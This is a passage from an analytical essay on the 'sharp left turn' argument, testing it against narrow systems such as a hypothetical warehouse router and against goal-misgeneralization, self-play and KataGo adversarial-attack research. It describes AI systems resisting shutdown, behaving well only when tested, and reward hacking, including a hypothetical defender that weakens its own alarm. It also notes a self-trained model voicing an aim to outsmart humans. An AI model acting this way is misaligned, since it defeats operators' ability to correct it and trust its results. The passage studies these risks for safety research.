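A narrow system could still follow Millidge's advice to be cautious. The router could stop and call a person whenever a layout looked unlike those in its training, which would cause some delay. This would work only if the router could recognise unfamiliar layouts, but a new building may look ordinary even though the relation between doors and orders has changed.

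OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some direct evidence on general models. Researchers added an intermediate stage of training on documents meant to encourage aligned behaviour. This affected the model's alignment on tests similar to the documents, but had less effect on tests that were less similar. On more realistic tests, in conversation and on longer tasks, the model scored about the same whether it was trained on aligned or misaligned documents. OpenAI calls these early negative results and still hopes that other versions of the method will generalize better. The results are evidence against the idea that alignment generalizes easily from any training that mentions it, but they cover only one model and one method, and the study did not measure how far the model's skills generalized by comparison.

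### Incentives to resist shutdown

In point 23, Yudkowsky explains why he expects capable systems to resist being switched off: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead." Almost any task goes unfinished if the machine doing it is switched off, so a system that reasons well about its task has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get them to do so.

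In point 24 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky compares training a system to accept shutdown with teaching it a false sum. If a system has learned the general rules of arithmetic through practice, its trainers may still get it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555 on problems like those in training. But the general rules still give 444, so the exception is likely to break on unfamiliar problems. Soares likewise expects the incentive to survive to overpower any habits that trainers add to keep a system easy to shut down.

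The coffee argument applies to the warehouse router, which delivers nothing while it is off. But this fact can affect the router's plans only if the router represents the possibility of being switched off and can work out how its actions make that more or less likely. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, places the threshold at the point where an agent knows that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers are agents whose behaviour it can model, and that the complicated world around it can matter to its goals. A router whose world model contains shelves, robots and benches is far below this threshold, however good its routes are.

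A cruder form of resistance requires much less understanding. Suppose that during training a supervisor often stops robots that pass her desk, and the router's score counts only delivered crates. Routes past the desk would score badly, so the router could learn to avoid them without representing the supervisor as a person or itself as a machine. Its operators could see the detours and remove the incentive by leaving interrupted runs out of the score. The router could not hide its habit, because deceiving the operators would require a model of what they believe.

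A single domain can, however, supply much of the necessary world model. A program trained only in network security learns about computers, running processes, logs and administrators' accounts. The computer it runs on is the kind of object it studies, and its ordinary work includes finding out how somebody might cut off access to a machine. The program might therefore come to represent the ways it could be shut down. A protein-structure predictor also covers only one domain, but it learns nothing that would let it do the same.

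Some limits refer only to things inside the domain, as the ban on strip-mining in Soares's story refers only to things inside Minecraft. The warehouse company might forbid robots to use the aisle beside the staff canteen. If every forbidden aisle in training had a yellow floor, the router might learn to avoid yellow floors. In a new building without yellow paint, it would then treat the canteen aisle as a short cut, and a better router would find more such short cuts. An incentive within the domain can thus lead a system to break a limit within the domain, even if the system knows nothing about its operators.

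These cases suggest restricting what a system can model instead of how many subjects it can learn. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes such an AI, which carries out tasks with only a limited understanding of other minds, its programmers and itself. Arbital regards it as one of few candidates for a restricted AI that would be safer but still capable of "game-changing achievements". In principle, such a system could have broad scientific skills and still lack the knowledge needed to deceive its operators. The restriction has serious drawbacks, because an AI that cannot understand people well is also less able to work out what they value, and it may be very difficult to keep its models useful but not dangerous.

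### Skills that nobody trained

Soares expects a dangerous system to acquire its most impressive skills without explicit training in them, as humans did with rocketry. Yudkowsky argues in point 11 that powerful skills would have to arise this way, because a company can let an AI fail at a video game a million times but cannot afford a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. An AI that can build it would therefore need to have generalized from cheaper and safer tasks.

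His example of how an AI could kill everyone combines several fields. The AI designs proteins, orders the corresponding DNA from online companies, and persuades or bribes somebody to mix the products in a beaker. A system confined to protein design could do the first step but would not know how to recruit anybody. This premise therefore fails for a narrow system more or less by definition, because a system that could learn to recruit people after being trained only on proteins would not be narrow.

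If the premise covers only new cases within a field, rather than new fields, it implies only that a system may become able to solve harder problems of the kind it already solves. For the warehouse router, this means faster deliveries in more unusual buildings. A program that attacks networks might learn to break into a kind of network its developers never tested, which could matter a great deal. The premise therefore supports the argument only where one domain is dangerous enough by itself.

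Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous level of intelligence, in point 3, differ in how many skills they require. Two need several: a system that can design a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to assemble the parts, and one that can hack enough machines to build something smarter than itself. But he also lists a system that is smart enough to build a nanosystem and has explicit permission to do so, so people have supplied the access it could not get for itself. Another can treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel of contact with them, which might take little besides extraordinary skill at persuasion. He is writing about AGI and does not claim that a narrow system could reach these levels, but the list shows that a system needs fewer skills when people grant it permission or when its one skill is persuading people.

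### From a wrong objective to a catastrophe

The asymmetry between capability and alignment can arise only if a system's skill works on new cases and its training failed to determine its objective. The warehouse router meets both conditions, and it sends many crates to the wrong benches. For a wrong objective to cause a catastrophe, the system must also be able to do great harm, and people must fail to stop it in time.

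The company could find the router's fault in an afternoon. If the two objectives disagree in half of the new layouts, the chance that they agree in ten randomly chosen ones is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Someone following the robots through ten layouts would almost certainly see a crate arrive at the wrong bench. The company could then switch the router off and retrain it with the new layouts included, and the router would not detect this or act to prevent it.

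Such a test would be harder to run on a general reasoner. Developers cannot draw ten sample cases from a field that they do not expect the system to enter. The system may also behave well during the test if it understands that they are testing it. For this reason, Yudkowsky argues in point 31 that developers cannot determine what a strategically aware AI is like by observing its behaviour. The router does not pose these difficulties because it lacks a general reasoner's breadth and has no world model that includes its operators.

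A narrow system's mistakes are not always visible, though. Yudkowsky notes in point 28 that an AI smarter than people in the domain where they use it will consider options they would not, and that they cannot check them all. He says this of AGI, but it applies equally to a superhuman specialist. Anyone can see which bench a crate is on, but a security program with a slightly wrong objective might leave a weakness that no human expert could recognise. Testing it on ten networks would not help, because nobody could tell which were still insecure.

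## Whether autonomous learning matters more than breadth

The warehouse router had stopped learning by the time the company sent it into new buildings, and that outside change exposed its wrong objective. A system that keeps learning can cause such changes itself, because each discovery gives it options that nobody has tested. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, his January 2025 review of the debate, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the danger comes from autonomous learning, in which a system makes discoveries and builds on them without people judging each step. If he is right, the number of domains a system covers might matter much less than how it learns.

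### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes starts with a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. He thinks this kind of progress needs three ingredients: people generate ideas, they select the better ones, and the good ideas accumulate for later ideas to build on. In natural selection, the equivalents are mutation, survival and inheritance. A system that only generates ideas can still be useful, but people have to sort its output and decide what to build on.

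Selection can work by experiment or by discernment, which is the learner's own sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what it already knows. Natural selection relies entirely on experiment, so it needs an enormous number of trials. Mathematicians working without a proof assistant rely entirely on discernment. Most science uses both, but Byrnes considers discernment more important because a scientist needs it to choose a worthwhile experiment and to understand the result. Discernment also improves with practice, even when nobody checks the answers.

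In Byrnes's account, a program that detects checkmate can judge only chess games, whereas people use discernment on proofs, business plans and military strategy. He expects a future AI to run the whole loop in any domain, as humans do. He describes general intelligence as "not knowing how to do something, and then being able to figure it out".

In January 2025 he judged that publicly available language models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake partway through an answer, but this did not change its permanent knowledge, whereas a scientist who notices a mistake drops the belief and later textbooks omit it. He expected developers to close this gap and warned that they might already be doing so.

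### How the loop could separate skill from alignment

A system that runs the loop for long enough changes its own circumstances, as humans did when their inventions gave them choices their ancestors never faced. Human methods of discovery kept working, because experiment and logic apply as well to biotechnology as to seventeenth-century physics. But nothing comparable kept human desires in line with reproductive fitness.

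Byrnes agrees with critics that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to injury, tests them in the Africa of the time, and leaves. She returns to find people drinking Coca-Cola and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev has seen other species behave strangely after the climate changed or a competitor arrived, but never one that transformed its own surroundings so much.

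Ev did not check on her creations for 100,000 years, but AI developers could check on theirs more often. If people reviewed each discovery before a system built on it, they could say what they wanted given that discovery. Byrnes accepts that this would make a large difference, but he doubts the practice will last. People already talk of AI making research ten times faster, and he thinks gains that large will come only from systems that can run the loop by themselves.

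In a reply to a commenter, he defines the sharp left turn as the transition from systems without open-ended autonomous learning to systems with it. He does not think the transition has to happen overnight, and guesses it might take a couple of years. He does not mention the number of domains in his definition, and one program made the transition in a single domain years ago.

### AlphaZero's self-play

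AlphaZero's program contains the rules of a game, but its neural network starts untrained. The program plays against itself, and at each move it searches possible continuations, using the network to estimate which are promising. When the game ends, the rules determine who won. Training then adjusts the network to favour the moves the search ranked highest and to predict the winner more accurately, so the program plays the next game slightly better.

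This loop has all three of Byrnes's ingredients. The search generates moves, the result selects among them, and the network accumulates what the program has learned. No human judges any step. The program also changes its own circumstances as it improves, because strong players reach positions that never arise between bad ones.

AlphaZero learned autonomously and far surpassed its starting skill, but it still played to win, which suggests that autonomous learning alone is not enough to cause a sharp left turn. One reason is that the rules scored every game, so its measure of success still applied when it tried something new. Ev's tests, by contrast, applied only to life in ancient Africa. AlphaZero's discoveries, such as openings that no human had played, also never gave it an option outside the game.

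The gap therefore arises only if the loop both runs by itself and leads to situations where the measure of success no longer matches what people want. A system that enters new fields is likely to reach such situations, but a system in a single field can too if its measure is only a proxy for what people want.

### When the measure of success is a proxy

Suppose a company uses self-play to train a program to defend computer networks. One copy attacks a simulated network while another defends it. Nobody can write an exact test for "secure", so the company scores the defender by the share of attacks that end without an alarm. The defender can raise its score by stopping attacks or by making the alarm less sensitive.

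Suppose one in every 10,000 defences the defender tries weakens the alarm, and any defence that does so scores better than every defence that doesn't. If the defender tries 100 defences independently, the chance that it finds at least one that weakens the alarm is about 1% (1 − 0.9999^100). After 10,000 tries the chance is 63%, and after 100,000 it is more than 99.99%. Once the defender finds one, training reinforces it, and later defences build on it.

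An inspector would probably find the defender doing its job after 100 tries. By 100,000 tries it would almost certainly be exploiting the alarm, although it had never left the domain of network security. This is closer than the warehouse router to Soares's stronger claim, that growing capability breaks good behaviour a system already had. The router's mistake came from a coincidence in its training layouts and was hardly affected by further skill, whereas the defender finds the flaw by learning more. The company could still catch the problem if somebody thought to check what the attackers had stolen instead of counting alarms.

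A proxy can have this kind of flaw even in a closed domain. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained one small model to write computer programs and another to predict the programs' output. They first considered rewarding the writer for output that was hard to predict. But the writer could make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes, which would teach the predictor nothing. They instead rewarded output that moved the predictor further in the direction it had recently been learning. They could avoid the problem because the flaw was simple and they understood it.

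Other self-play methods for language models use proxies because no exact answer is available. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) had a model invent questions on a given topic and answer each one several times, then rewarded the most common answer. If six out of ten attempts at a multiplication gave the same wrong answer, this method would reward it. The models still improved on tests of multiplication, algebra and programming, so the majority was presumably right often enough. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. The paper acknowledges that where answers can't be checked, the quality of these scores limits how good the trained model can become.

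### Pope's account of the human leap

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that humans rose by partly overcoming a bottleneck that AI training does not have. Nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, but humans began to pass some of their knowledge on through culture. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

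AI developers discard far less learning, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and the resulting model keeps what it learned. They train each new flagship model from scratch, but with several times more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier work would add comparatively little. Pope concludes that there is no billionfold reserve of discarded learning that could produce a sudden leap. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to centuries of gathering new knowledge, and sees no reason to expect a sudden jump in an AI's generality unless its training data broaden too.

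He accepts that progress could be fast, because an AI might help design better AI or might gather and refine its own training data. He considers the second route riskier because the feedback could move a system away from human values, though he thinks people can manage the risk. Byrnes worries about much the same process.

Pope also expects existing alignment techniques to keep working after future advances. He lists eight techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques. He did not test this, though he urges others to. Most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more efficient, and none gives a model the ability to learn by itself after training. Even if tests confirmed his prediction, they would therefore provide little evidence about the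 transition that concerns Byrnes.

Byrnes replies that Pope has explained only how ideas spread, which is part of the first ingredient. Language models already absorb huge numbers of human ideas, but without selection and accumulation they cannot go far beyond those ideas. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that new data would be the main limit on an AI's progress. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and many published results still need a good analysis.

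Pope's argument gives more reason to expect that a narrow learner will stay narrow than that it will improve slowly. Games of Go contain no information about chemistry, so AlphaZero could not learn chemistry by playing more of them. Byrnes's point about published papers does not apply to AlphaZero either, because it cannot read them. But in a closed domain, a simulator can supply unlimited data, so a narrow learner can become superhuman very quickly without the new experiments that Pope expects to slow a system down. In an open domain such as biology, a narrow learner would still have to wait for laboratory experiments.

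### Whether good judgement survives the loop

Millidge concedes that a system may exploit flaws in the model that scores it. This concession matters more for autonomous learners. He says the danger could arise when a system optimises directly against the scoring model, is much more powerful than that model, and has no penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. He adds that such a difference in power is typical of current systems. An autonomous learning loop that runs for a long time against a learned scoring model could easily meet all three conditions.

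Byrnes adds that many rounds of discovery may change the concepts people used to express an AI's preferences. Suppose people one day replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that prevents cancer. Whether Ev would be pleased depends on whether she cared about DNA or about heredity in general, and her tests never required her to decide.

Millidge's argument works well for Go, where anyone who knows the rules can tell who won, even if AlphaZero would beat them every time. It works less well for network security, where a person may have to find the same weaknesses the program was supposed to find in order to judge whether a network is safe. How well the argument applies to a narrow learner therefore depends on how hard it is to judge results in its domain.

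Byrnes also considers an AI that runs the loop on one technical problem, such as designing a protein that folds into a chosen shape. An optimist would say its discoveries will be about proteins and won't change its motives. Byrnes worries that an AI able to rethink protein chemistry might also rethink what it wants. He reports Soares's view that such research requires thinking about one's own thinking, which leads a system to re-examine its goals. Byrnes is not sure he agrees, and says he would need to know how the AI learned before calling this step safe or doomed.

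AlphaZero became superhuman without any such reflection, because the rules of the game determined which strategies succeeded. A protein-design system that chose among candidates by simulation or laboratory tests might do the same. If progress in protein design required the broad discernment Byrnes describes, developers would probably have to use something closer to a general reasoner and restrict its tasks. Only the system's deployment would then be narrow, and its learning loop could still turn to other subjects.

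### Language models that set their own tasks

AlphaZero learned only the game it played, but self-play has also improved language models on tasks outside the self-play training. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model invent small programming puzzles and then solve them. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from examples. A computer ran the code to check each answer. The model received the most reward for inventing puzzles it solved occasionally, and none for those it always or never solved.

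The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, without human-written problems. The ordinary version gained an average of 3.2 percentage points on programming tests and 10.9 on mathematics tests. The version its makers had specialized for code gained 5.0 and 15.2. Both improved more in mathematics, which the puzzles did not target, than in programming.

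Zhao and colleagues report that six models trained on human-selected code problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. This average exaggerates the contrast with the self-trained model, because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that its makers had already trained to follow instructions. That version was better at mathematics and had less room to improve. The other two started from the same code model as the self-trained one and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far below its gain of 15.2.

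Self-play may have improved the models' use of mathematics they had already learned. Both had been trained on large amounts of text before the experiment, and the instruction-trained Qwen scored 37.0 in mathematics without self-play, close to the 38.4 that the ordinary version reached with it. Llama-3.1-8B, which started much lower in mathematics, gained only 3.4 points. The experiment therefore shows that autonomous training on one kind of task can improve a broadly trained model at another, but not that a narrow system can become general. Developers cannot assume that a broadly trained model's gains will stay in the domain where it trains itself.

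Cowsik and colleagues started with random networks, so their predictor had no pretraining. It trained only on the output of self-generated programs, yet it became steadily better at predicting ordinary text, images and speech. By the end it could also learn simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from a few examples. Random programs from the same language helped much less, so the improvement depended on the loop selecting useful ones. The researchers used samples of real text and DNA to choose training settings, but not to train the predictor.

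The researchers attribute the result to patterns that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. This gives some support to the idea of a common core of good reasoning, but their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and better prediction falls far short of competence in a science. Their training domain was also unusual because, unlike Go, a general programming language can describe any process a computer can carry out. They add that self-play cannot supply facts about a particular world. A model could learn to recognise a repeating pattern this way, but it could not learn the name of a city or the toxicity of a chemical.

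Developers can add such facts from outside. *Search Self-play* (2025) gives the model that invents the problems access to search tools, so it can go beyond what it already knows. This relieves the shortage of new data that Pope describes, and it means the domain is no longer closed. Some methods still have trouble accumulating gains. *SPELL* (2025) reports that when a model that answers questions and a model that scores the answers take turns improving each other, the gains often level off after a limited number of rounds.

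These studies mainly measured skill, so they cannot show whether the models stayed aligned as they became more skilled. Zhao and colleagues noticed some worrying reasoning from the self-trained Llama model, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked for more research on safety. A few strange passages do not establish that the model had such a goal, or that self-play caused the passages. The model chose its own puzzles, but the researchers still rejected programs that used certain software packages capable of damaging the computer they ran on.

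## What agents trained in a single domain show

In a simple computer game, researchers can measure an agent's skill separately from the goal it pursues. Since 2021, several teams have used such games to test whether a narrow system can keep its skill in new situations but lose the intended objective, and some of their agents did. Superhuman Go programs, by contrast, kept trying to win but played disastrously in unusual positions.

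### Games in which two goals coincide

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents to play simple arcade games from pixels alone, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Most of the agents trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, too many to memorise, so they had to learn some general skill at the game.

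In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin unless the coin was in its path.

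"Move right" and "go to the wall" both explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right". But the agent's critic, a second component that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The two components had thus learned different objectives, neither of which was to get the coin.

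In the next game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another version, the agent trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This is a failure only if the designers cared about lines, since nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in smaller mazes without dead ends. The paper notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects in time in these mazes, so success there demonstrates little skill.

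Keys and chests is a maze game that rewards the agent for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, and the agent learned to value keys as if they were the reward rather than a means to it. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

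The keys-and-chests agent went wrong despite having a correct score throughout training, but a flawed score can produce similar behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned model that scored its play gave points for being close to success.

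### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that ends up in the wrong place may be pursuing a wrong goal, or it may simply be lost. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell the difference by comparing two explanations of the path it took. On the first, it was an "agent" heading for some goal. On the second, it was a "device", which responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The probability of a path τ on the first explanation is a sum over all the goals R that the agent might have:

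p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here η(R) is how likely the goal R seemed beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal is to take the path τ. A similar sum over possible devices gives p_device(τ). If the sum over goals is larger than p_device(τ) and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization.

The researchers tested this on paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of about 7%. These results support the measure but are not evidence about trained systems, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition has no formal threshold for a "low" reward.

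In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added the condition that the system must be able to do the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. Otherwise they count the failure as a lack of skill. Neither definition requires the system to represent its goal explicitly.

One example from Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated three-dimensional world, often by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe its own negative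 rewards. Nobody had designed this agent to fail, but many of the paper's other examples were deliberately constructed, and Shah and colleagues warn that those examples therefore provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

### Agents that change their own surroundings

In the games described so far, the researchers changed the situation, but in two of Shah and colleagues' experiments the agent's own success changed it. Both experiments used gridworlds, which are games played on a small board of squares.

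In the first, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played games of 200 steps. In the longer games it often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps stopped seeking shields once the monsters were gone.

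The second gridworld has no separate test, because the agent never stops learning. It gets a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree is about 22% with five trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear the forest in most of the 256 copies of the world, and for a long time it got almost no reward. Eventually it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the one-in-a-million chance to zero, the forest never grew back.

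Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Soares's stronger claim that growing capability itself undoes alignment. The agent began doing damage only when its skill increased. But it may just not have learned yet what happens when the trees run out, and may never have had a distinct goal of chopping as fast as possible. The score was also correct throughout, so the agent could still learn better behavior wherever the forest could grow back.

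### How much variety training needs

The obvious remedy is to train on cases where the two goals differ. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The corner-seeking mouse was harder to correct, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

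Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured this more systematically in three similar games. They varied the share of training levels that separated the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept seeking the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, and the keys-and-chests agent needed about the same share. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

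These results suggest the warehouse example is too optimistic. A single layout in which the named bench was not the one nearest the door would have proved the router's objective wrong, but it probably would not have corrected the router.

Training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal because it only approximately maximises the average score. Suppose a perfect mouse earns 1 point in every level, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a corner-seeking mouse earns nothing in those, so it averages 0.99. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop at the corner-seeking mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of levels where the two goals diverge is no larger than the training's margin of error, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal.

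To fix this, they choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible policy's score. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the program gave the corner-seeking mouse only levels with the cheese elsewhere, the average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1, giving training a strong signal to correct the behaviour. The researchers prove that an idealised version of the method rules out this kind of failure on any later mixture of levels drawn from the range available in training.

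Practical versions of the method did better than ordinary training in most cases. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, every version the researchers tested taught the mouse to find it. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by supplying the exact best score for each level. When it had to estimate that score in the keys and chests game, it did worse than ordinary training. When no training level distinguished the goals, the method could work only if its random edits to levels created some that did.

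The developers need a way to generate situations that would reveal a wrong goal and a score that is still correct in those situations, but they do not have to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. A narrow system with a good simulator may meet both conditions, which is an advantage over a general one. The network defender that learned to weaken its alarm would not meet the second condition, since its score was wrong in the cases that mattered. Another proposed remedy, in *CoinRun* (2023), let an agent keep learning in the test levels without reward information, and the paper reports that the agent generalized correctly.

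Developers of practical systems have also failed to include the relevant variety in their training data. Shah and colleagues mention a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another program was more likely to detect pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Both systems worked in a single domain, although it is a stretch to say that an image classifier has a goal.

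### Which wrong goal an agent learns

More recently, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether developers could predict what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents trained in two stages, usually with a different target in the second. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 runs per pair.

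The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were fairly orderly, even though training had never rewarded any consistent preference between them. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would pick more often in the remaining pairs. About 90% of the predictions were correct.

Shape influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour. Both teams used networks of the same broad type, so the difference probably comes from details such as the particular objects. A developer therefore could not safely apply a rule of thumb from one maze to the other. Because of this, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its whole training history. They report that it predicts well, including for kinds of training it was not fitted to,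 but so far only in mazes.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the second target's new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. A company that retrained its warehouse router on better layouts might therefore find that the router kept some of its old preference for the loading door.

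### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The maze agents were not especially good at any task, but KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo could still lose to an opponent that amateurs beat.

Researchers trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could check what KataGo's network would play in any position but had no access to the network's internal workings. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per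 move even on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary won without playing good Go, by steering the game towards positions that KataGo badly misjudges, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate fell only when it was too late, often one move before it lost the group. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the approach from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

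KataGo's objective does not seem to have changed in these games. The rules still determined who won, and the program still chose the moves it rated most likely to win. But its ratings were wrong, which was a failure of skill in the domain where it was superhuman.

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its practice games from such positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

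Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was one that KataGo's developer had added to later versions of the program. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

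| Defence | Result against earlier adversaries | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known losing positions | No losses to the original adversary | Version of December 2023 lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits; version of May 2024 lost 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost only a few percent of games, given enough search | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits to one adversary; lost 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 to another |
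| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits to the original adversary | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks take more computation, and the nine-round version, when it could search longer, held up fairly well against one new adversary. But none made the program reliable. Most successful attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped position, and a human player could handle every variation about equally well. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining the two designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was less vulnerable but not immune.

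Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits them. The autonomous learning that made these programs superhuman may therefore also have caused the weakness. The researchers think that training against a wider range of attacks, or using methods with a varied population of opponents, might eventually remove it.

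### Why one fails before the other

Differences in what varied during training largely explain both sets of results. CoinRun's obstacles changed from level to level, so the agent had to learn robust skills, but the coin never moved, so the agent didn't need to learn a robust objective. In Go, every finished game tested whether the program was pursuing a win, but self-play rarely or never reached the positions that later defeated it. The sphere-visiting agent fits the same pattern, since its training included neither an upside-down view nor a misleading partner. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments. It suggests that a narrow system can show the asymmetry in either direction, depending on which part of its domain the training left out.

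None of these agents had a model of its operators or of itself, so the experiments are relevant to the premise that training doesn't determine which objective an agent learns, but not to the premise about resisting shutdown. The stakes were also low, since researchers could restart a maze or a game of Go as often as they liked. They also usually knew which failure they were looking for.

The two kinds of failure also differed in how hard they were to cause. Moving the coin was enough to expose the CoinRun agent's wrong objective, while KataGo had been in public use for about three years before Wang and colleagues built a program specifically to find its weakness. Against ordinary opponents, KataGo's skill held up very well. A narrow system with a wrong objective could be just as competent in nearly every situation it met, and the sharp left turn argument requires no more skill than that.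 In network security, though, such a system would face opponents looking for the situations where its skill fails.

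## Whether superhuman skill in one domain brings general reasoning with it

KataGo became far better at Go than any human and still cannot do anything else. If every skill were like this, developers could make a system as good as they liked at one task without creating the general reasoner that Soares describes. But Yudkowsky expects that training a system hard enough on most useful skills will produce ways of thinking that also work on other subjects, whether or not its developers want this.

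### Red cars and blue cars

In point 8 of MIRI's edition of his list, Yudkowsky claims that the best and most easily found methods for solving the problems developers care about will also solve problems they would rather leave unsolved. For example, a system can't learn to drive red cars without also being able to drive blue ones.

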